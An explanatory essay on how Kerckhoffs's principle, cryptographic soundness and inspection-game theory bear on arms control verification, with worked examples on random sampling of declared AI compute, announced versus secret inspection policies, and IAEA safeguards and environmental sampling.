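# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret inspection methods in arms control

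## What the principle demands, and what an inspector can keep secret

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep the promises they make in weapons treaties. The *inspector* is the party that checks, either a rival state or an international body such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff check that civilian nuclear material does not go into bombs. The *inspected state* is the one whose compliance is in question. In a treaty between two rivals, each fills both roles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how the nuclear powers in such treaties reported the number, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons. Each then checked the other's report with satellites, radar that tracked missile test flights, and visits on which inspectors mostly took simple measurements.

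*National technical means* are the satellites, sensors and other remote systems that a state runs for itself. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the term has appeared regularly in US–Soviet agreements since the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. SIPRI places unlimited *on-site inspection* at the other end of the scale, as the most intrusive form of monitoring. States bargain hard over on-site inspection. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

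Any inspector has to decide how much the inspected state may learn about the checks. Cryptographers long ago settled a version of this question with *Kerckhoffs's principle*, the rule that a system must stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the *key*, a small secret that its owner can easily replace after a leak. Relying mainly on the adversary's ignorance of how the system works is called *security through obscurity*, a term security engineers use as an insult. Arms inspectors have had less reason to reject obscurity, because they have often gained from a technique or a visit that the inspected state did not expect.

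The disagreement now matters for agreements on artificial intelligence, because engineers are still designing the checks. *Baker* is fairly hopeful, because large AI projects depend on thousands of highly specialised chips. He reads the nuclear record as showing that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verification can be reduced to a size that nuclear inspectors have managed before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic, because treaty monitoring has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can validate against objective standards, and there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. The two positions are compatible, since Baker is concerned with hardware and the 2026 paper with the behaviour of AI systems, and in both cases someone has to decide what the inspected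 state is allowed to know.

### The rule of 1883

In *La cryptographie militaire* (January 1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who taught German in Paris, set out what an army should want from a cipher. Messengers had carried coded dispatches by hand for centuries, but the telegraph had recently changed what armies needed. As Guillot (2013) explains in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, the problem had been keeping a message confidential, and it became protecting a communication system with many users. Kerckhoffs made the same distinction, noting that plenty of ingenious tricks will serve a few people who exchange letters for a while, whereas army commanders must correspond for an unlimited time, cannot change their arrangements whenever they please, and should never carry anything that would help the enemy read a captured dispatch.

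Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically. It must not need to be kept secret, and it must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands. This second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The cipher must work over the telegraph, and one person must be able to carry and operate it. Finally, using it must not require mental strain or knowledge of a long list of rules.

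Kerckhoffs used "secret" there to mean the *material part* of the system (tables, code dictionaries, mechanical devices), not the key. If too many people hold a codebook, an army can lose it in any engagement that involves one of them, even without a traitor. So an army that uses a secret system has to restrict it to a handful of commanders in chief, which gives up most of the benefit. He wanted the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if it suited them.

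In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon stated the rule mathematically. He modelled a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, and gave each key a probability. He assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", meaning that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, and lacks only the key in use. Shannon gave two replies to the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system.

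One reply is that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic, hence safe, and in the long run realistic, because the designer must expect the enemy to find it out eventually. The other reply is more technical and is useful to inspectors. Shannon observed that if the codebreaker does not know which of three familiar types of cipher produced a message, the choice of type can be treated as part of the key. If the three are equally likely, hiding which one is in use adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, to the secret, and so provides as much security as a key of that length.

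Shannon also compared his assumption to the one in game theory that the opponent finds out one's strategy. A strategy can include random choices, and the opponent then knows their probabilities but not their outcomes. Inspectors can likewise announce a random inspection policy without revealing the outcomes in advance.

Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, defines the principle as the demand that security lie only in the choice of keys, while everything else "should be considered public knowledge". The designer must therefore treat the method as public while building the system, but nobody is obliged to publish it, and its owner may have good reasons to keep it secret.

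A cipher can be kept secret even when its security doesn't depend on secrecy, as SKIPJACK, a cipher of the US National Security Agency (NSA), shows. SKIPJACK was a classified algorithm, meant for chips that would encrypt sensitive communications while letting law enforcement recover the keys with authorisation. In 1993 the government invited five outside experts to examine it. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) assumed that an attacker knew the algorithm, and concluded that its strength against codebreaking did not depend on its secrecy. The strength came from its 80-bit key, which was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard cipher of the day, so a search through all keys would take 2²⁴ times as much work. The reviewers estimated that if the price of computing halved every eighteen months, it would be 36 years before breaking SKIPJACK cost as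 little as breaking DES did in 1993.

The reviewers gave two reasons for classifying the algorithm, both unrelated to protecting messages. Anyone who knew the algorithm could build devices that worked with the official ones but left out the access for law enforcement, and publication would also have exposed design techniques that NSA used in ciphers for classified data. An inspector may likewise have reasons to keep an instrument classified, and can do so without treating the classification as a reason to expect the instrument to catch a cheat.

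### Why designers assume that the enemy will know

Secret methods leak, and the risk grows with each additional user, copy and year of service. Kerckhoffs gave an example from Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole the French general Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

A leaked method is also harder to replace than a leaked key. An army whose codebook is stolen has to compile, print and distribute another. Guillot takes the principle to mean that, since every security system keeps something secret, the secret should be whatever is easiest to change after disclosure. Petitcolas similarly argues that any secret is a place where the system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

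Kerckhoffs was more cautious about keys than this suggests. He agreed that any system must allow the key to be changed at will, but he thought this a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the thousand mishaps of a long campaign. In the field, months may pass before a replaceable secret is actually replaced.

Kerckhoffs also thought ciphers needed scrutiny. By his account, a French military attaché sent home an enciphered dispatch during the Russo-Turkish war on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The Minister of War asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key, and he succeeded in a few hours. Kerckhoffs blamed the army's overconfidence partly on a shortage of serious work on codebreaking. He argued that officers who had studied how ciphers fail would stop making the blunders that give keys away.

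Machine learning provides many recent cases of the same mistake. *Adversarial examples* are inputs designed to make a trained model err, such as an image with tiny changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defences, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that other researchers quickly showed most of them to be incorrect. A common fault was testing a defence against existing attacks, which had been tuned to beat other defences. The paper argues that evaluators should assume an attacker who has studied the defence and adapted to it. It treats success against an attacker who does not know about the defence as the bare minimum, and as no evidence of how the defence will fare against later attacks.

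They also point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure. An adversary searches for the failure rather than sampling at random and, if it finds the failure, uses it every time. So a long run of successful field trials with hosts who were not trying to cheat is weak evidence that a detection technique will work on a host who is.

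Hiding a method can still be useful. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) review the long debate among security researchers and accept that secrecy can add to a system's other protections. If a designer builds in every good protection and also keeps the system's workings secret, attackers may well have a harder time, since they must figure out those workings before they can start. But Hall and colleagues consider it a mistake to rely on secrecy as the main protection, because it creates false confidence and, over time, makes the design worse, as fewer people look for flaws.

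How well does the scrutiny argument carry over to arms control? Only partly, I would expect a cryptographer to concede.

In computing, people who find flaws have reasons to report them, because companies pay bounties and conferences publish attack papers. Hall and colleagues also cite a caveat from the security writer Bruce Schneier that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws they find. Under a treaty, the inspected state has the strongest motive to study an inspection method, but it gains by keeping any flaw it finds to itself. Publication alone will therefore not bring flaws to the inspector's notice, and the inspector needs its own people, or neutral ones, to look for them.

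Johnston and Warner, whose job at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States was to defeat security devices, make roughly this complaint in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*. Among the warning signs that a measure merely looks secure, they list promoters who think it nearly impossible to defeat and a lack of close examination by anyone with a hacker's habits. They recommend genuine attempts to defeat a device, early and repeatedly, before designers finish it and changes become impractical.

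SKIPJACK gives some idea of what closed review can and cannot deliver. The 1993 reviewers lacked the time for an evaluation on NSA's scale, so they concentrated on how NSA had designed and tested the cipher and ran several tests of their own. The government released the algorithm on 24 June 1998. A day later, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) circulated findings from several hours of work in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. After a week, the same group had an attack on a modified variant, described in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (1998). That attack did not break SKIPJACK itself, so it did not overturn the 1993 verdict. Still, outsiders learned a good deal about the design within days of seeing it, and a state that obtains an inspector's method can expect to learn quickly too.

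### Soundness, and the order of the quantifiers

Kerckhoffs and Shannon were concerned with hiding messages. An inspector instead needs to be able to catch a false declaration even after the inspection method is disclosed. Cryptographers define this property precisely as *soundness*, the guarantee that a false claim passes with at most a small stated probability, whatever the cheater does.

The definition comes from Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In their setting a *prover*, with unlimited computing power, tries to convince a *verifier*, who can do only a modest amount of computation but can flip coins and ask questions. The prover corresponds to the inspected state and the verifier to the inspector. Write $V$ for the verifier's procedure, $r$ for its coin tosses and $P^*$ for any strategy a cheating prover might adopt. With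 an error bound $\varepsilon$, soundness requires that, whenever the claim is false,

$$\text{for every } P^*:\quad \Pr_{r}\big[\,V \text{ accepts after dealing with } P^*\,\big]\le \varepsilon .$$

The inspector fixes $V$ first. The definition then allows *every* $P^*$, including strategies devised after years of reading $V$. The coin tosses $r$ come last, and the probability is taken over them alone, not over guesses about what the cheater is like or how much the cheater knows. As Goldwasser and colleagues put it, the verifier need not trust the prover or know its program; it is enough to trust the randomness of its own coins.

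Reversing the order of the quantifiers in the definition of soundness gives the much weaker statement that for every cheating strategy $P^*$ there is *some* check $V$ that would catch it. This holds for any cheat that leaves a trace, but it is of little use to an inspector who must choose the check before seeing the cheat. An inspector with a secret technique relies on a claim between these two. It expects that the inspected state chose its $P^*$ without knowing $V$, and that a $P^*$ chosen this way will fail. The inspector may be right, but the likelihood depends on an estimate of how little the other state knows, and the definition of soundness gives no bound on that.

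An example from the 1989 paper shows how a fully public procedure can defeat a cheater with unlimited computing power. Take two whole numbers, $x$ and $y$. Call $y$ a *quadratic residue* modulo $x$ if it leaves the same remainder on division by $x$ as some perfect square. The prover claims that $y$ is not a quadratic residue. The verifier then runs $n$ tests, as follows:

1. It flips a coin and picks a random number $z$ that shares no factor with $x$.
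2. On heads it sends the remainder of $z^2$ on division by $x$. On tails it sends the remainder of $z^2y$.
3. The prover must say which way the coin fell.

If the claim is true, the numbers sent on tails are not residues, and a prover with enough computing power can tell them from the others. If the claim is false, both kinds of number are residues and follow the same distribution, so no amount of computing can separate them. A cheating prover who knows everything about the procedure except the coin tosses can then only guess. The probability of guessing right in all $n$ tests is $2^{-n}$, which is less than one in a million for twenty tests.

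The tosses here must stay secret until the prover has answered. In a variant by László Babai, called Arthur–Merlin games, the prover sees every toss the verifier makes, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite a result that this variant can prove the same class of statements. The prover still cannot see future tosses when it makes its move. Similarly, when an inspector samples from a declaration, the inspected state must fix the declaration before it learns the sample. Once the declaration is fixed, the inspector can make the sample public.

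### Five kinds of secret

Secrecy in inspection covers several quite different things, and Carlini and colleagues give a test for sorting them. They say a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an adversary who interacts with the system cannot extract it. Randomness that the defender chooses afresh each time qualifies, so long as the defence still works when the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector that the defender adds to every output of a model fails the test, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

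Applied to inspection, the test gives these results.

| Secret | What the inspector withholds | Small? | Easy to replace? | Safe from extraction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | The items, sites or dates that chance has selected | Yes | Yes | Yes, if draws are independent |
| Key | A number that encrypts or authenticates an instrument's data | Yes | Yes, given access to the instrument | Only if the instrument resists tampering |
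| Method | That a technique exists, or how it works | No | No | No, use tends to reveal it |
| Sensitivity threshold | The smallest trace or discrepancy that a technique catches | Yes | Sometimes | No, probing narrows it down |
| Human or intelligence source | Who or what told the inspector where to look | Yes | No | No, acting on a tip can expose it |

The *inspection policy* is the rule, including its probabilities, by which the inspector decides what to check and when. A *draw* is the particular selection of items, sites or dates that chance produces under that policy. A draw is tiny, and even a list of 100 items chosen from 1,000 fits in under 60 bytes. If a draw leaks, the inspector draws again, and if the draws are independent, a state that has seen fifty old ones learns nothing from them about the next.

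Keys are nearly as good as fresh coins, but a key stays in use for longer. An instrument may use the same key for months to prove that its readings are genuine, perhaps inside a building that the inspected state controls. The state then has time to attack the hardware and many exchanges to learn from. *Soundness in the Public-Key Model*, by Micali and Reyzin, shows that soundness, a single notion in the classical model, splits into four distinct notions in a setting with public keys. A protocol can satisfy one and fail another, so an inspector who replaces fresh coins with a long-lived key has to check which of the four it still satisfies.

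*Methods* meet none of the requirements for a good secret. A technique involves instruments, laboratories and trained people who all know something about it, and finding another may take years. A secret method is also hard to use. If the inspector accuses a state based on a secret measurement, the state and everyone else will ask how the inspector knows, and a convincing answer reveals the method. Kerckhoffs attacked the code dictionary because it was this kind of secret, bulky, held by many people and worthless once lost.

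Shannon's treatment of the unknown cipher offers an inspector a partial alternative to secret methods. An inspector with three techniques, all of them public, can roll a die to decide which one to bring. The inspected state then faces a random choice among known methods, which the inspector can repeat next month. A cheat that defeats two of the three techniques still runs a one-in-three risk on each item the inspector checks, and knowing this does not help the state reduce the risk.

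A *sensitivity threshold* can be a single number, like a key, but it is harder to replace after a leak because the instrument's physical detection limit usually sets part of it. The inspector can freely choose only the alarm level above that limit, and could pick it at random for each visit, which would make it a draw. If the threshold is fixed, a cheating state could also work it out, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to locate it among 1,000 possible values. The state will not want to collect those answers by setting off alarms, but calibration runs and small variations in declared material may supply some of them at no risk.

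The remaining category is *human and intelligence sources*, such as defectors, informants, intercepted conversations and technicians who say too much. Johnston and Warner think that inspectors' informal observations and dealings with host staff can be so valuable that even a technically worthless procedure can be worthwhile if it gets inspectors on site. The secret may be as small as one name, but no procedure can generate a replacement. An inspector who goes straight to the right locked room also reveals to the host that somebody talked. Exposure can get a source killed, a risk that none of the criteria for computer systems takes into account.

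So draws pass the test outright and keys pass it conditionally. The other three may still catch cheats, sometimes very important ones, but an inspector cannot include them in a soundness claim, because that claim has to hold for a state that already knows about them.

### 1,000 segments

Suppose a state declares the computing work that its AI chips have done and divides the record into 1,000 segments. Twenty segments are false and hide work that an agreement forbids. The inspector picks 100 segments at random and checks each, perhaps by rerunning it.

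Assume first that the check always recognises a false segment. A given false segment stays out of the sample with probability 0.9. All twenty stay out with probability of roughly $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. The exact calculation, for a sample that never picks the same segment twice, is

$$1-\binom{980}{100}\Big/\binom{1000}{100}\approx 0.88 .$$

The inspector catches the state about 88% of the time, even if the state knows the sample size, the odds and every detail of the check.

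If the state studies the check and learns to forge segments that pass half the time, each false segment exposes it with probability 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the probability of detection falls to about $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The inspector can restore it to about 88% by increasing the sample to 200 segments, provided the state cannot tell which forgeries will pass. If the state can run the check itself, it will submit only the forgeries that pass.

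In that case the chance of detection is zero, whether the inspector examines 200 segments or all 1,000, and repeating the inspection every year won't help without a better check.

The chance of detection is also zero if the draw leaks before the state has fixed its record, because the state can then put all twenty false segments among the 900 that won't be inspected. If the state learns only 50 of the 100 selected segments, the chance of detection is still about 66%. Even after a total leak, the inspector can make a new draw, which restores the chance of detection to 88% for the next declaration.

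Suppose, finally, that the inspector has a second check that recognises every forgery and that the state has never heard of. The inspector then has an 88% chance of catching the state, but the chance it can guarantee is zero, because a guarantee must also hold if the state has heard of the second check and learned to beat it.

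## Announcing the inspection policy while hiding the draw

Inspections spread over months are harder to plan than sampling from a record of finished work, because the record stays fixed, while the inspected state watches the inspectors come and go and can change its behaviour after each visit. Mathematicians have modelled this contest as an *inspection game* since the early 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) reports that the first models dealt with a nuclear test ban, and later ones with accounting for nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). With such a model, one can calculate separately how much the inspector loses by revealing the inspection policy and how much by revealing the draw.

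### Dresher's game

*A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), by Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, considers an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, retell the problem with a customs inspector and a smuggler. They also state an important assumption, that the smuggler knows how many inspections there are and learns of each one as it happens.

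Von Stengel (2016) solved a more general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The game lasts $n$ periods, the inspector has $m$ inspections, and the state intends up to $k$ violations. In each period, the inspector decides whether to visit and the state simultaneously decides whether to violate. If the inspector visits during a violation, it is always caught and the game ends. If the inspector stays away, any violation succeeds and earns the state a reward, and the game continues without the inspector learning whether one occurred.

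The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. Both sides get 0 if the state acts legally throughout. If a violation with reward 1 succeeds, the state gains 1 and the inspector loses 1. If the inspector catches a violation, the state loses a penalty $b$ and the inspector gains $b$. Both players may use a *mixed strategy*, a rule that gives each move a probability. An inspection policy is a mixed strategy, and the draw is the move selected at random under that policy. The *value* of the game is the average result that the inspector can guarantee.

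For a single intended violation with reward 1, and fewer inspections than periods, von Stengel's formula for the value reduces to

$$v(n,m)=-\frac{\binom{n-1}{m}}{s(n,m)},\qquad s(n,m)=\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{n}{i}\,b^{\,m-i}.$$

The inspector should visit in the first period with probability $s(n-1,m-1)/s(n,m)$, then apply the same rule to the periods and inspections that remain.

### Two periods and one inspection

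Take two periods, one inspection, one intended violation, and a penalty of 1. Then $s(2,1)=1+2=3$ and $s(1,0)=1$. The inspector visits in period one with probability 1/3, and the value is −1/3. These are the inspector's payoffs, depending on what each side does in period one:

| | State acts legally | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector stays away | 0 | −1 |

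The top left entry is −1 because the inspector has used the only inspection, so the state will violate in period two without being caught. The bottom left entry is 0 because the inspector will certainly visit in period two, so the state will comply.

A state that has read the inspector's policy can violate at once or wait. If it violates at once, it has a 1/3 chance of getting caught and a 2/3 chance of succeeding, so the inspector's average result is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. If it waits, there is a 1/3 chance that the inspector uses up the visit and leaves period two uninspected, which again gives −1/3. Neither plan is better than the other, so knowing the number 1/3 does not help the state choose.

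So the inspector can state the 1/3 in the treaty without doing any worse. The same holds in any zero-sum game, because a best mixed strategy is one that does as well as possible against an opponent who knows it.

Unlike announcing the policy, announcing the inspection date raises the inspector's loss from 1/3 to 1, because the state can then violate in whichever period has no inspection. If an informant learns the date half the time without the inspector noticing, the average loss rises to 2/3.

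Even with a perfectly hidden date, the inspector loses 1/3, because once the state has seen the single visit, it knows that no other will follow. If the inspector could visit unseen, choosing each period with probability 1/2 would reduce the loss to zero. If the state can see visits, tossing a fresh coin in each period would also reduce the loss to zero, because the state would learn nothing about period two from a visit in period one. This produces one visit on average, but sometimes two and sometimes none. Von Stengel mentions a similar arrangement as a possible extension, in which the treaty fixes an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomising device, rather than a number of visits. The inspector must then have the staff and the legal right to make more visits than the average.

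Suppose that twenty suspicious tremors occur in a year under a test ban, that the state wants to hide one test among them, and that the penalty is 1. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.72 with the three inspections that Khrushchev offered and 0.37 with the seven that the United States wanted. Both figures assume that the state knows the full inspection policy, so the difference comes entirely from the number of inspections.

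In von Stengel's game, the inspector can publish the whole schedule of inspection probabilities on the first day without having to revise it after learning more. The best probability of a visit depends on the periods left, the inspections left and the penalty factor, and not on how many violations the state intends or has already got away with. Von Stengel also proves that this holds only when the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward. If a final violation completes a bomb and the penalty does not grow to match, the best probability depends on how close the state is to a bomb, which the inspector may not know.

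### Inspector leadership

Zero-sum payoffs are convenient but doubtful. A textbook chapter, *Inspector Leadership* (1996), points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that in practice the inspected party behaves legally in the vast majority of cases. Catching a violation is also bad for the inspector, because the treaty has failed to prevent it. Once the model includes this shared interest, publishing the policy can bring a benefit.

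Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, noticed that the inspector can announce a mixed strategy in advance, but the state cannot openly threaten to break its promise to comply. When the inspector announces its strategy and commits to the announced probabilities, game theorists call it *inspector leadership*.

In a variant of the two-period game, the inspector loses 1/2 from a caught violation, half the loss from an undetected one. The state's payoffs are unchanged. Without an announcement, the two sides settle into an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Von Stengel's formulas give the following comparison.

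| | No commitment | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the inspector visits in period one | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance that the state violates in period one | 2/3 | 0 |
| Chance of a violation at any time | 7/9 | 1/3 |
| Inspector's expected loss | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| State's expected gain | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The inspector uses the same probability in both columns, and only the state's response changes. At exactly 1/3, the state is indifferent between violating now and waiting. If the inspector commits to slightly more than 1/3, waiting is strictly better for the state, so the inspector can get as close as it likes to the result in the right-hand column. The state loses nothing on average, so it has no reason to resist the announcement.

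Von Stengel proves, however, that under leadership the state acts legally only until the inspector has used up its inspections. It then violates in every remaining period, up to its intended number of violations. In the two-period game this happens a third of the time. With twenty tremors, a penalty of 1 and one intended test, an inspector with three inspections uses them all before the last tremor with probability 0.72, and one with seven does so with probability 0.37.

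Heavier penalties make the inspector much less likely to run out of inspections early, because a lower probability of a visit in each period is then enough to deter violations. If the penalty is nine times the reward, the chance of running out early falls to 0.19 with three inspections and to about 0.001 with seven. Drawing independently in every period leaves no period in which a violator is safe from inspection. A violation then always has a negative expected payoff if the probability of a visit exceeds $1/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the ratio of penalty to reward. This threshold is one half when $b$ is 1 and one tenth when $b$ is 9.

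### Why the state must believe the announcement

Leadership gives the inspector a reason to break its announced policy. If the state is going to act legally in period one, a visit uses up the inspection and achieves nothing, so the inspector gets −1 by visiting and 0 by staying away. A state that expects the inspector to reason like this will violate in period one. The commitment works only if the inspector will make visits even when it expects to find no violation.

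Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides each period whether the inspector visits, with a probability that the state can verify. The state must not learn the outcome early. Before each period, the inspector could seal a card marked 0, 1 or 2 in an envelope that both sides guard. The state then names 0, 1 or 2, and the inspector visits if the two numbers add up to a multiple of three. If the state picks at random, the chance of a visit is 1/3 whichever card the inspector sealed, and if the inspector picks at random, the state cannot predict the result. After the period, both sides open the envelope and check that the inspector followed the rule.

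Even if a state believes the announced odds of inspection, they won't deter it if inspections are too unlikely to detect a violation. In *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, Kilgour and Brams (1992) model inspections that may miss a violation. When both sides choose simultaneously, no equilibrium has the state complying for certain. An inspector who credibly commits to an announced strategy can secure certain compliance, but only if the probability that an inspection detects a violation is above some threshold. With a reward and penalty of 1, the threshold is one half, because below it the state expects to gain from a violation even if it is inspected every time. A state that has learned to defeat the inspector's technique may push the detection probability below the threshold, and then no announced frequency of inspections will deter it.

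Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, bring in false alarms. Their inspector announces beforehand which measurements will count as an alarm, so even the alarm level is public. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a violation goes unnoticed and $\alpha$ the chance of a false alarm against an innocent state. Let $d$ be the state's gain from an undetected violation, $b$ its penalty for a detected one, and $f$ what a false alarm costs it. In the simplest version of their model, with fixed costs, the state prefers to comply when

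$$b(1-\beta)-d\beta > -f\alpha+2f\alpha = f\alpha .$$

To be deterred, a state must expect to lose more by violating than it would from false alarms if it complied. If $b$ and $d$ are both 1, and a false alarm causes a loss of 1/2 and happens 10% of the time, the inspector needs a detection rate above 52.5%, compared with 50% if there were no false alarms. An inspector who tightens the alarm level to catch more violations also accuses more innocent states, which reduces the benefit of complying. Avenhaus and Okada say that various international safeguards systems use the leadership principle.

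### Models in which disclosure hurts

The results so far assume that the state knows how many visits the inspector can make, how good they are and how much damage a violation would do. Work on defence against terrorism drops the assumption that the inspector has nothing to hide about itself. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) models a defender that moves first and can tell the truth about how it has allocated its resources, lie about it, or say nothing.

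Whether disclosure or secrecy is better for a defender depends on what each side knows. Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) explain in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* that truthful disclosure is always at least as good as secrecy when both sides have complete information, but that secrecy or deception can be strictly better when the attacker is unsure what type of defender it faces. In their multiple-period model, a defender can use secrecy and deception, sometimes for more than one period, to achieve security at lower cost.

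An inspectorate could benefit from keeping its staffing private. Suppose there is a 60% chance that it has enough staff to visit and a 40% chance that it doesn't, and only the inspectorate knows which. The game lasts one period, with a reward and penalty of 1. If the inspectorate must disclose its staffing, the state violates whenever it is understaffed, and the average loss is 0.4. If the inspectorate never discloses its staffing, the state faces a 60% risk of a visit and complies, so the loss is zero.

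The state complied because it knew the figure of 60%, so this is less of a win for secrecy than it looks. An inspectorate that could commit itself before learning its budget might publish "we will come with probability 0.6" and get the same compliance. The unknown staffing acts as part of the random draw, much as Shannon's unknown cipher acts as part of the key. Hiding the policy does add deterrence when the inspector learns of its weakness too late to commit, or when the state overestimates the inspector. But a state that underestimates the inspector will violate under secrecy when knowing the truth would have deterred it.

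Such an advantage shrinks with repeated contact. Zhuang and colleagues note that attackers often probe a system several times before they succeed. An inspected state can likewise observe how many inspectors arrive each year.

The economist Edward Lazear would sometimes publish the draw as well as the policy. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) asks whether schools should tell pupils exactly what an exam will cover, using police on a road as a metaphor. His answer depends on how hard the material is to learn and how much monitoring costs. When learning is hard, he argues, the school should announce the exact requirements, because this concentrates pupils' incentive to study on that material.

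A simple version of the road shows why. Police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains 1 per mile by speeding. If the fine is 5 and the patrols are hidden, the expected fine is 0.5 per mile, so everybody speeds everywhere. Announcing where the patrols are at least slows traffic on the 10 watched miles. If the fine is 20, the expected fine is 2 per mile, and hidden patrols slow traffic on all 100 miles.

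Announcing the patrols works here because each mile driven slowly has value on its own, and drivers who slow down on one stretch do not speed up on another to compensate. But if a state that wants to conduct one secret weapon test knows which ten days inspectors will come, it will test on another day, and its compliance on those ten days is worth nothing. An inspector should consider publishing dates only where violators cannot shift their violations to another time or place, and where hidden visits are too rare, or penalties too low, to deter violations everywhere.

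### Unannounced inspections in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made the same division in INFCIRC/153, its model agreement for safeguards under the NPT. The Agency normally gives advance notice of routine inspections, at least 24 hours for the more sensitive facilities and a week for the rest, and names the inspectors and the facilities they will visit. Paragraph 84 also allows it, as a supplementary measure, to carry out a portion of its routine inspections without notice, "in accordance with the principle of random sampling".

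The state knows from the agreement that unannounced inspections will occur and on what principle. Whenever practicable, the Agency must also advise the state periodically of its general programme of announced and unannounced inspections, including the general periods in which it foresees them. The Agency withholds the particular day, which gives more protection when the general periods are wide. If the programme lists only spring, the state has learned part of the draw and knows that an unannounced inspection is less likely in autumn.

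INFCIRC/153 also limits the number of visits, so here too a state can count them. A facility with no more than five effective kilograms of nuclear material (a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment) may receive at most one routine inspection a year. In von Stengel's game with one inspection, twelve monthly periods and a penalty of 1, the inspector should choose each of the first eleven months with probability 1/13 and the last with probability 2/13. The expected loss is then 11/13, or about 0.85, compared with 1 if the state knows the month. Hiding the date of a single visit reduces the expected loss by only about 0.15 because the other eleven months go uninspected.

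The Agency's real position is better than the model implies, for two reasons. In the model, an inspector can detect a violation only while it is happening, but material that a state has removed will still be missing at the next stocktaking. The Agency can also seek special inspections in addition to routine ones. The model fits best when a forbidden activity leaves little trace, which is also when a cap on visits weakens inspection most.

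Safeguards researchers have proposed making inspections more random. Lu and Teichmann's *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections* describes a way to meet set targets for the probability and timeliness of detection with fewer resources. Inspectors interfere less with plant operations, and their visits are more effective because they are unpredictable and more intensive. Fishbone, in *International Safeguards*, describes choosing at random whether to make each inspection visit, so that only a fraction take place, and considers the approach promising in particular situations but in need of practical tests.

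Such tests would have to measure how fast a plant's operators can hide what they have been doing. A week's notice helps them little if removing the evidence takes a month, but if it takes two days, a week's notice does as much damage as publishing the inspection date.

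## When the inspected state did not expect the technique

Plant operators who get a week's notice can remove everything they expect inspectors to look for, but they will leave behind evidence that they do not recognise as evidence. The best historical support for using a technique the state does not expect comes from two IAEA investigations, in Iraq in 1991 and in North Korea in 1992. In both countries inspectors wiped up dust, and laboratories found in it traces of nuclear work that the government had denied or left out of its declaration.

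### How dust gives a plant away

*Environmental sampling* means collecting dust or swipes and analysing the tiny traces of nuclear material in them. It works because no industrial process can stop minute traces from escaping, and the best filters only reduce the amount, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

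The traces can reveal enrichment through their *isotopes*, atoms of one element that differ in mass. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to 3–5% for most power reactors and far higher for an effective weapon. It also leaves behind *depleted* uranium, which contains less than 0.7% uranium-235. A speck with an unnatural share of uranium-235 is therefore a sign of enrichment, though the enrichment may have happened somewhere other than where inspectors found the speck.

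Inspectors wipe walls, floors and machinery with small cotton swabs from a clean kit. At the IAEA's laboratory, staff screen the samples with X-ray and gamma-ray instruments, and partner laboratories in several countries analyse duplicates. The laboratories can detect a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium.

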